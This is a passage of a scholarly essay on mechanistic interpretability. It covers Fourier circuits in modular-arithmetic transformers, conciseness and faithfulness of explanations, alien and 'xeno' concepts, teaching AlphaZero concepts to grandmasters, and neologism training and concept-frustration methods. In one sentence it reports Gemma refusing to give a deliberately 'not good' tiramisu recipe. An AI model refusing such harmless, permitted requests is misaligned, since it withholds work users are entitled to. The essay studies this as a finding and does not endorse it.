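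The OR and AND labels are compatible for the same reason. Each keeps one distinction among the values 0, 1 and 2 and drops another. They conflict only if someone also claims that the next layer uses one distinction and ignores the other. An interpreter can settle that by changing the unit's value from 1 to 2 and seeing whether anything downstream changes.

Explanations that point to different parts of a network need a different experiment. A circuit passes the deletion test if it can do the task alone, and two circuits can both pass. If interpreters disagree about which of the two the intact network depends on, they can disable each in turn while leaving everything else in place.

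The permutation dispute was partly about vocabulary and partly about facts. Representations and cosets both describe the individual units correctly, as the corners of the triangle illustrate. But the two teams also disagreed about what the network does, specifically whether its hidden layer multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues could restate much of what each team had said, but they had to replace the multiplication step and fill in what the coset account left open.

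The untrained Pythia models belong in neither group. Someone could match two contradictory algorithms to such a model, but it would be pointless to ask which is right or whether they are compatible, because the model uses neither to do the task.

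## Which explanations an interpreter can reach

The permutation dispute suggests that, besides the weights, an interpreter needs concepts that make an explanation short enough to find, follow and use.

### Faithful enough and short enough

Suppose an interpreter with background theory *B* wants to explain a network *M* on some range of inputs. An explanation *E* is within their reach if

error(*E*, *M*) ≤ ε and *L*(*E* | *B*) ≤ ℓ,

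where ε is the largest error their purposes allow and ℓ is the greatest length they can manage.

The error measures explanatory faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define by comparing the values an explanation predicts at each layer with the network's activations there. Comparing only the outputs would be too lenient. A network that multiplies by adding logarithms gives the same answers as one that looks up products in a table, so the first network's outputs would match an explanation that wrongly described it as using a table.

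*L*(*E* | *B*) is the length in bits of *E* for a reader with *B*. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) measure conciseness by this length. They distinguish conciseness from parsimony, which counts the entities an explanation mentions, and from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. These three measures can rank the same explanations differently.

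It is harder to say what ℓ should be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of input examples. These conditions still allow a very wide range of lengths. For a network with 100 billion parameters, the square root of the parameter count is about 316,000, which in characters is a short book. Raising the parameter count to the power 0.9 also meets the conditions, but gives about 8 billion characters, far more than anyone could read.

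### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer in which the effect of *B* is easy to count. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Adding hours on a clock face amounts to adding angles, and they found that the network adds angles on several circles at once.

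On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. As *a* runs from 0 to 112, its position goes round the circle *k* times. The network then works as follows:

1. It looks up cos(*w*ₖ*a*), sin(*w*ₖ*a*), cos(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ*b*) in its embedding, a table with a row of 128 numbers for each of the 113 possible inputs.
2. It combines them to get the position of the sum, using cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*) and the matching identity for the sine.
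3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the frequencies.

For the right answer, every cosine in step 3 is 1. One circle would hardly be enough, because at frequency 1, an answer wrong by one would still score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one about −2.

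Now suppose three readers want a description of the embedding, and that it contains nothing but these five frequencies.

| What the reader knows | What the description has to contain | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only how to read a table | All 113 × 128 entries | 14,464 |
| Linear algebra | Ten columns of 113 entries, and ten rows of 128 that say how to combine them | 2,410 |
| Linear algebra and Fourier analysis | Five frequencies, and the ten rows of 128 | 1,285 |

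Fourier analysis describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A reader who knows it can generate the ten columns from five frequencies, because each frequency gives one cosine column and one sine column. The frequencies are whole numbers between 1 and 56, so specifying all five takes about 22 bits. A reader who knows only linear algebra has to specify each of the columns' 1,130 entries, which takes about 18,000 bits at 16 bits per entry.

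The same reader can find the ten columns, see that later layers multiply and subtract certain pairs of entries, and predict the output correctly. But they have no reason to expect the result to depend only on the sum of *a* and *b*, so they can only confirm this by checking all 12,769 pairs. A reader who knows Fourier analysis recognises the identity in step 2 and can see why the result must depend only on the sum.

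These counts are idealised. The real embedding has a noticeable component at a sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly use. Including the sixth frequency would raise the last two counts to 2,892 and 1,542. The embedding also has small remainders at other frequencies. Other networks trained on the task use between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, so the shortest description could have from 771 to 2,056 numbers.

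The evidence is firmer for the matrix that turns the network's 512 hidden units into scores for the 113 answers. Nanda and colleagues approximated it with the ten waves, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size. Counted the same way, this matrix has 57,856 entries. Linear algebra reduces these to 6,250 numbers, and Fourier analysis reduces them to 5,125.

They also tested whether the explanation is faithful. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the cosines in step 3, the loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. The explanation is close enough to the network for most purposes, but the lower loss shows that it isn't exact.

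### A network that looked disordered

Similar networks trained on modular multiplication looked much less orderly at first. In 2024, two groups reported that these networks use all the frequencies, not just a few, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that both groups had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

With 7 in place of 113, the right order is easy to find by hand. The powers of 3, modulo 7, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number from 1 to 6. So each of these numbers has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 likewise include every number from 1 to 112. Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' and analysed it with the numbers listed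 in each order.

| Measure | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Concentration of the frequencies (0 is perfectly even) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Hidden units with over 85 per cent of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

In the new order, the network seems to add on circles just as the addition network does. Nguyen reports similar results for ten prime numbers and for about 80 per cent of the random seeds tried with 113. The evidence in this short workshop paper comes from patterns in the weights and activations. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Nguyen did not remove the four frequencies to see whether the network fails, so the algorithm is plausible but less well confirmed.

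The earlier researchers already had the mathematics they needed. One of the two groups had even found discrete logarithms in weights it worked out by hand for a different kind of network. Given some number theory, the explanation was short, but nobody had looked for it in the right place. So *L*(*E* | *B*) can be small even when *E* is hard to find.

### The invariance theorem

There is a well-known mathematical objection to making length depend on the reader. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* in a programming language *U*, meaning the length of the shortest program in *U* that produces *x*. The invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, is about any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V*. There is a constant *c*, which depends on the two languages but not on *x*, such that for every *x*

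|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is because we can write a translator in *U* that runs any program in *V*. The translator followed by the shortest *V* program for *x* is a *U* program for *x*, so *K*ᵤ(*x*) is at most *K*ᵥ(*x*) plus the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. If background theories are like programming languages, two interpreters' shortest explanations differ in length by at most a fixed amount. This amount would be negligible for a large enough network, so theory-ladenness would hardly matter.

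The objection has some force even for the small addition network. Every wave obeys the rule

cos(*w*(*a* + 1)) = 2 cos(*w*) cos(*wa*) − cos(*w*(*a* − 1)),

and so does the sine. A reader who has never heard of either could therefore generate a column from its first two entries and one multiplier, using nothing but multiplication and subtraction. Five multipliers and twenty starting entries would replace the 1,130 numbers, and the total would fall from 2,410 to 1,305. The reader without Fourier analysis needs a long description only if they don't discover the rule.

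But the theorem compares the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. It also leaves out how long a program takes to run and how hard it is to understand. The rule for generating a cosine fits on one line, but a student may need weeks to learn enough trigonometry to see why the network works. People have limited time and memory, so a translation that exists in principle may be useless to them.

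The constant may also be large compared with the explanations people can use. If an expert needs ten pages and a beginner needs the same ten pages plus a 300-page textbook, the constant is 300 pages. That would hardly matter in a million-page explanation, which nobody would read, but it can put a ten-page explanation out of the beginner's reach.

The theorem shows that someone can shorten any single explanation to one symbol by inventing a language in which that symbol stands for the whole explanation. Claims about *L*(*E* | *B*) are therefore informative only if *B* is fixed beforehand. An interpreter who invents a concept while studying a network has to count the concept's definition as part of the explanation.

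### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write *C*_M for the set of concepts a machine has and *C*_H for the set a human has. If *C*_M lies within *C*_H, the human can immediately understand every concept the machine uses. Otherwise, some machine concepts are new to the human, who may be able to learn them with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. If a network relies on many of them, interpretability may fail no matter how good the methods are.

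People have different concepts, so there is no single *C*_H. A concept is alien only if no one could learn it. Discrete logarithms are familiar to number theorists and new to most doctors, but they are not alien, because a doctor could learn the idea from a paragraph.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a concept to be impossible to translate. Any variable that a network computes can be defined in familiar terms by the arithmetic that produces it, although this may run to billions of steps. A concept can therefore be alien only if all its definitions are too long for any person to grasp. Alienness then comes in degrees, and better notation or more time could make a concept less alien.

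An interpreter may also be unable to understand a network that has no alien concepts. Suppose a network has memorised ten million unrelated facts and uses each on the rare occasions when it applies. Any one of them would be easy to explain, but nobody could learn them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network's ur-explanation may consist partly of memorised answers and faulty rules of thumb. An interpreter can hope to understand such a network only through an explanation that omits most of it.

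### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. The principle applies to intelligences that contain implicit explanatory knowledge and fall within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. The strong version says that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak version says they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, external memory and other aids.

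They argue only that the field needs the weak version, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves it. They don't argue that either version is true, but they do offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can understand any other mind of the same class.

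The analogy has the same weakness as the invariance theorem. A person with enough paper could carry out every step of a language model's arithmetic and would understand the model no better afterwards. Being able to simulate something is therefore not enough to understand it, and the analogy gives no reason to think that a short explanation exists.

A better reason for optimism is that humans and networks learn about the same world, so they may come to share concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks an argument that philosophers use to defend the reality of scientific entities such as electrons. It holds that a theory's accurate predictions would be a miracle if nothing in the world corresponded to the theory, and the same would apply to a network that predicts well in new cases. They use the argument to show that features are real, but it also suggests that networks pick up real patterns,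 many of which humans have already named. Shared concepts may be especially likely in language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote.

A pattern can be real without anyone having a concept for it. The evidence that networks converge on the same representations is also disputed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who found much weaker evidence that models share an overall organisation after allowing for the effect of model size on similarity measures. The same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models. Pierucci and colleagues also note that two networks could share a concept that no human has.

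The successes of interpretability also provide some support. Nanda and colleagues explained their network in terms mathematicians already had, and Nguyen probably did the same. These cases are favourable, though, because the tasks come from well-understood mathematics and the networks are tiny. They make it less likely that networks are always incomprehensible, but they are weak evidence about large networks.

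The words "most" and "important" also leave the weak version open to many readings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained as a possible measure of "most". By this measure, the weak version might be true even if the unexplained few per cent contained what an interpreter most needed to know, as in Vaintrob's example of counting short word sequences.

### What Xeno-Interpretability argues

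Pierucci and colleagues ask how anyone could investigate the pessimistic possibility. They use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that humans have no adequate concept for.

One imagined case is a feature that responds to deceptive promises, musical cadences that do not resolve as expected, exceptions that change the meaning of a legal rule, and late branches that change a computer program's result. A person might call this feature "violated expectation". But the feature might follow a more precise rule that covers only some violated expectations, and there may be no human concept that matches that rule.

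A counting argument shows that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. A property can be treated as the set of states that have it, and Georg Cantor's theorem implies that there are more sets of states than finite descriptions.

Real networks store numbers to limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Suppose a layer has ten units, each either on or off. It has 1,024 possible states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of states. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one set in 16 million has one. An interpreter can always describe a set by listing its states, but for a large network the list would be impossibly long.

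The argument is correct, but as Pierucci and colleagues say, it shows nothing about which properties trained networks use. A similar count shows that the next unit in a network could not use most of the properties. Suppose this unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the ten units. Its ten weights and one threshold take up 176 bits at 16 bits each, so it can draw at most 2¹⁷⁶ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, and each one it can draw has a 176-bit description. In general, a network's weights provide a finite description of any distinction it draws.

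For a large model, that description may run to billions of numbers. Explanatory Optimism was meant to answer whether a much shorter one exists, which cannot be settled by counting.

### Locating a representation without interpreting it

*Xeno-Interpretability* draws a useful distinction between identifying a representation experimentally and interpreting it semantically. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it reliably, measure when it is active and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what distinction it represents. In the addition network, someone who knows only linear algebra could identify the ten columns, delete them and see that the network fails, but could not say that the columns are positions on circles.

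Pierucci and colleagues propose to search for xeno-representations by putting identification first:

- **Stability.** Researchers look for a structure that recurs across prompts and data sets, and if possible across methods.
- **Causal effect.** They strengthen or remove it and measure what changes, whether or not the change means anything to them. They compare the result with interventions of the same size in random directions, and confirm it on new data with a procedure fixed in advance.
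- **Geometry.** They measure how many dimensions the structure has, what lies close to it, and which transformations leave it unchanged.
- **Resistance to labels.** Only then do they try to interpret it. The structure is a candidate if labels remain weak or keep changing while everything else about it stays the same.

They have not yet carried out this programme, and all the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical. One of them, the echoid, makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. They say humans can describe it completely, so it is hard to see why it counts as a xeno-representation.

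A more serious problem for the programme is that its proposed tests cannot distinguish a structure that no human concept fits from one for which nobody has yet thought of the right concept. In 2024, the multiplication network would probably have been a good candidate, since it had a stable structure that the best available method described only as a dense mixture of frequencies. The difficulty disappeared once someone listed the numbers in a different order. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. The search would still be worthwhile, because it would give researchers a list of things that matter in a model and that nobody can yet explain.

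Identifying a representation also depends on theory. An interpreter has to decide whether to look for directions, regions or curved surfaces, and which changes count as the same effect. They can name the representation later, but must choose a kind of structure before searching.

Pierucci and colleagues also point out that most methods look for human concepts, so we can infer little about what else is there from the fact that researchers mostly find human concepts. This is a fair objection to treating past successes as evidence for optimism, but it isn't evidence that alien concepts exist, since the same methods would have found mostly human concepts whether or not they do.

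### How much human language captures

Researchers can make progress by measuring how much of a network's activity people can put into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe two recent methods. One is the natural language autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One part of it turns an activation into a written description, and another part tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much of the activation's information the description preserves.

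This comes close to a direct test of whether an explanation is both faithful and short, but it depends on the background theory of the autoencoder's second part, which reads the explanation, rather than a person's. The two parts are trained together and might come to use odd word choices as a code, which would improve the reconstruction without helping a person who read the text. A poor reconstruction would be just as ambiguous, because the missing information could be an alien concept, noise, or a familiar detail that the description had no room for.

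The other method, the Jacobian Lens, finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call the representations it finds, which the model can put into words, the J-space. They describe the J-space as a kind of global workspace, and it covers only part of the model's activity.

J-space shows what a model can readily put into words, but people may be able to understand much more about the model than that. For example, a model might track how many brackets are still open in a piece of code without that information ever leading it to mention brackets. This counter would be outside J-space, but a programmer would easily understand it.

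Language models are probably relatively easy to explain in human vocabulary, because they learn from human writing. Networks that learn from other kinds of data may depend more on concepts nobody has named. Pierucci and colleagues mention networks trained on data from electronic noses, whose chemical sensors divide up smells differently than human noses do.

Proteins provide a more developed example. In InterPLM (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They compared the latents with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists record what is known about parts of proteins, such as where other molecules bind. When a latent is active on the parts that share an annotation, an interpreter can use that annotation as a tentative label for the latent.

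As with Network Dissection, a latent can get a label this way only if somebody has already recorded the property it represents. A latent that matches nothing might represent something biologists have not discovered, or something they know but have not entered in the database. It might also be an artefact of the autoencoder, like some of the latents that appear with only one random seed. Retraining the autoencoder could rule out some artefacts, but finding out what a genuine latent represents might take a new experiment on the proteins.

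## Whether interpreters can acquire the missing concepts

An interpreter who lacks a concept may be able to learn it, as a doctor could learn about discrete logarithms. Learning is harder when a network uses a concept that no person has yet, because no human can teach it. Chess is a good place to try learning such concepts, since AlphaZero plays better than any human and learned entirely from games against itself.

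McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that a probe can recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although the network had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans do not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

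### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another, some concept accounts for the preference, and that this concept is a direction in activation space. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

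*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t* up to *T*.

The concept is then at least as strongly present at every step of the preferred continuation as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. A vector of zeros meets these conditions as stated, so the procedure presumably also required a minimum difference. They used only positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late.

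This produced many vectors, which the researchers put through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions exemplifying the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Students learned much more this way than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

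The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 dimensions and those for human games in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters.

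The novelty filter measures what people have played, but a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex chess idea is related to a known one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has won a world championship of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's move and its main continuations, and finally tried four new positions per concept. Nobody told them which concept a position belonged to.

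According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes didn't give the wrong reasons for it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
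| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One concept, on which a player's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, illustrates what the players had to learn. In one position, the player moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

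Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what these two positions have in common. They also found statistical links between the new concept and concepts that already have names, including gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are a clue to the concept's meaning but fall well short of a definition.

### What the scores can show

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. If it were right, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Because the scores change by whole numbers, the smallest standard error that fits these counts and the reported average is about 0.32. In a cruder test that compares only the 8 rises with the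 2 falls, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about 11 per cent of the time.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues compared the AI students they taught with others trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A player who studies a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might learn only that the answer is often a quiet move that breaks the usual rules. That would help with the new positions even if the player had learned none of the concepts being taught. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players this strong look for such moves anyway. They may be right, but comparing the grandmasters with a second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have provided much better evidence.

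The study was presented as a proof of concept, which is fair. Four of the world's best chess players chose moves closer to AlphaZero's after studying for an hour, and at least some of the improvement may be due to the concepts.

### New words for people and machines

The grandmasters had no words for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpreters need such words. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. What it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, and someone who uses the ordinary word is likely to overlook the differences. A new word, or neologism,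 would remind them. It would also be short, and people could combine it with other words, as English speakers did with "house" to get "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be able to replace any missing word, but say it would be too cumbersome. Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than their title, that the existing vocabulary is inefficient. This inefficiency still matters when people can only follow short explanations, because a new word, like "logarithm", has to be learned only once. But the word helps readers only if they understand its definition, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

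They also propose a way to teach a new word to a language model. They add a new token *w* with its own embedding *E*_w, the row of numbers that the model uses for that token, and put it into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a response you think is *w*". For each request *x*, they supply one response *y*_c that fits the intended concept and another *y*_r that doesn't. They then adjust *E*_w to minimise the average of

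*L*(*x*, *y*_c, *y*_r),

where *L* is now a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the first response relative to the second. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

They tried this on Google's Gemma. Two of their demonstrations convey a human concept to the model:

- **Length.** When they asked for answers of several hundred words, Gemma never reached the requested length on the test questions. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word, many more answers did.
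- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. A new word for "different from the previous answer" made the guesses much more varied.

In the third demonstration, which goes in the other direction, Gemma scored its own answers, and a word was trained on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for extremely good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. This is a real finding about the model's preferences, but it is easy to state in ordinary English.

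### Asking a model what a word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples. On average, the words moved it 92 per cent of the way. Only the word for long answers did badly, at 36 per cent. The method also worked well for four of five more complicated concepts, such as one related to islands.

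They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although they had never trained it on descriptions of them. It described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They checked a description by putting it in the request in place of the new word. The descriptions moved the model 83 per cent of the way on average, compared with 39 per cent for the best one-word synonyms.

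One very odd synonym that Gemma listed, for a word Hewitt and colleagues had trained on single-sentence answers, was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length of answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models and not to people.

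These experiments show that a single trained embedding can carry a concept, and that a model can often describe it. But all seven concepts were human ones, and the experiments tested the descriptions by their effect on the model, without testing whether people learned anything from reading them. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that a stronger model assigns a higher probability. This concept is closer to a machine's own, and a person can use the word in a request without knowing what such answers have in common.

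### Communication in both directions

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe interpretability as a communication problem, in which people convey concepts to machines and learn concepts from them. Ayonrinde has also proposed treating interpretability as two-way communication. This approach gives the interpreter a way to discover misunderstandings. In a conversation, someone who has misunderstood a word will usually misuse it eventually, and the other person can object.

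The grandmasters received fixed continuations and could not try a move of their own to see AlphaZero's answer. After studying a solution, one player wondered about a different White move and guessed that Black would answer the resulting setup by advancing the pawn on the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues later analyzed this line and gave the same pawn move. The guess is better evidence of learning than a correct answer to a puzzle, because the player had not seen that continuation. Schut and colleagues suggest that future studies let players explore positions with AlphaZero.

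### Detecting that a concept is missing

Before interpreters can learn a missing concept, they need a reason to think one is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect missing concepts. They imagine someone who believes the earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who goes down towards the centre of a round earth gets closer to both poles. The person lacks the concept of depth, so the two distances seem to behave inconsistently.

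Their method compares three models that all start from the activations of the same large network:

- A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of human concepts and bases its answer only on these. It supplies a direction *q* for each concept.
- A sparse autoencoder supplies directions *d* without any human list.
- An ordinary classifier predicts the answer directly. Its sensitivity to small changes in the activations determines how much each direction matters for the task.

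They use this sensitivity to calculate a similarity between −1 and 1 for any two directions. Let *Z* be the similarity between two human concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to a direction *d* from the autoencoder. The three are frustrated if

sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁*S*₂).

For example, suppose the two polar distances have a similarity of −0.6, and their similarities to depth are −0.5 and −0.4. The product of the last two is 0.2, which is positive, and *Z* is negative, so the three are frustrated. The score for a pair of human concepts is the largest absolute value of this product among the directions that frustrate the pair. If depth were the only such direction, the score would be 0.2.

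Parisini and colleagues first simulated the two earths 50 times each. Frustration was higher on the round earth (*p* = 0.005), but a version of the measure based on ordinary angles between directions showed no clear difference. They then ran 600 simulations in which they controlled how the hidden concepts related to the known ones. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when these relations conflicted than when they agreed, but ordinary classifiers were not.

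They also trained models on two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and distinguishing photographs of gulls from photographs of terns. The concepts for the sarcasm task were positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity of sentiment. For each task, they trained one concept bottleneck model on two of the concepts and another on all three. Frustration between those two concepts was higher in the model trained without the third, but the difference was only just significant in each task (*p* = 0.0488).

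People already knew and had labelled the withheld concepts, so these tests do not show that the method can discover an unknown concept. If the method did flag a possible unknown concept, an interpreter would still need to rule out an artefact and work out what the autoencoder's direction represents.

Frustration is also weaker evidence of a missing concept than Parisini and colleagues' word "contradiction" suggests. Three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, all have negative similarities to one another without being inconsistent. Frustration can also be zero when a concept is missing. This happens whenever a classifier responds to only one direction in activation space, because every similarity is then 1 or −1 and the signs always agree. The best possible classifier for the researchers' 600 simulations is of this kind, so the scores there must come from ways in which the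 trained classifiers differed from it. The method is a promising way to find signs that a concept may be missing, but a low score is no reason to think that a list of concepts is complete.

### Using a concept and understanding it

The main objection to all these attempts is that someone may learn to use a concept, or to predict what a model will do, without understanding it. Anyone who has read about "lack" can use it to get shorter answers from Gemma and can predict that it will work, but they still don't know why. Similarly, a grandmaster who picks AlphaZero's move more often might have learned to recognise a type of position without knowing what the move achieves.

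The objection is good, but answering it shouldn't require people to put a concept into words, since chess players know many things they would struggle to define. Schut and colleagues partly addressed the problem by reading the players' notes and rejecting correct moves made for the wrong reasons. More demanding tests could better distinguish understanding from imitation.

One test of whether players have learned the concept would mix cases that share only the concept with the teaching examples and cases that look similar to those examples but lack it. For the bishop manoeuvre, the researchers could move the black king to the other side of the board, where the advanced pawn no longer exposes it. A player who has learned only that AlphaZero tends to provoke pawn advances would still move the bishop to g5, while one who understands why it does so would see that the reason no longer applies.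 This test would also address the worry that players had simply learned to look for strange moves.

Interventions could also test whether someone has learned a concept. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the vectors for familiar strategic concepts in AlphaZero's network, it solved more puzzles on those themes. They could do the same with a new concept and ask a grandmaster to predict how AlphaZero's choice would change. To answer correctly, the grandmaster would need to know what the concept contributes to the decision, not just which decision usually follows.

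A person who understands a concept should also be able to correct mistakes in using it. Researchers could mix AlphaZero's moves with plausible but worse ones and ask the players to find and fix the mistakes. The original study's scoring worked against this ability because it always treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves were just as safe and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. The grandmaster also explained that AlphaZero had calculated that the game was a draw, so every drawing move was equally good by its calculation. That comment shows a better grasp of AlphaZero than copying the move would have, but the study would have given no point to a player who acted on it.

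The word "lack" is enough for someone who only wants shorter answers, but someone who has to judge whether a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations needs to pass at least the tests of transfer and correction.

### Which concepts get taught

When concepts are selected for teachability, the selection again depends on the learner's existing concepts. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they were the most likely to grasp new concepts. But their teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the learner, and they note that teaching an AI may differ from teaching a person. The filter discarded 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and may have removed some that a grandmaster would have learned easily while keeping some that suit only a network that already resembles AlphaZero.

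The other methods also limit which concepts can be found. Researchers can train a neologism only if they can collect examples that fit the concept and examples that don't, and frustration reveals a missing concept only if that concept disturbs the relations between concepts already on the list. AlphaZero's concept vectors and the measurements of frustration both depend on the assumption that concepts are directions. A concept that nobody could learn would probably never reach a human pupil in a study like the AlphaZero study. Success with the concepts that do reach people is therefore evidence that people can extend their vocabulary, but it is little evidence for or against Explanatory Optimism, which concerns most or all of what matters in a network.

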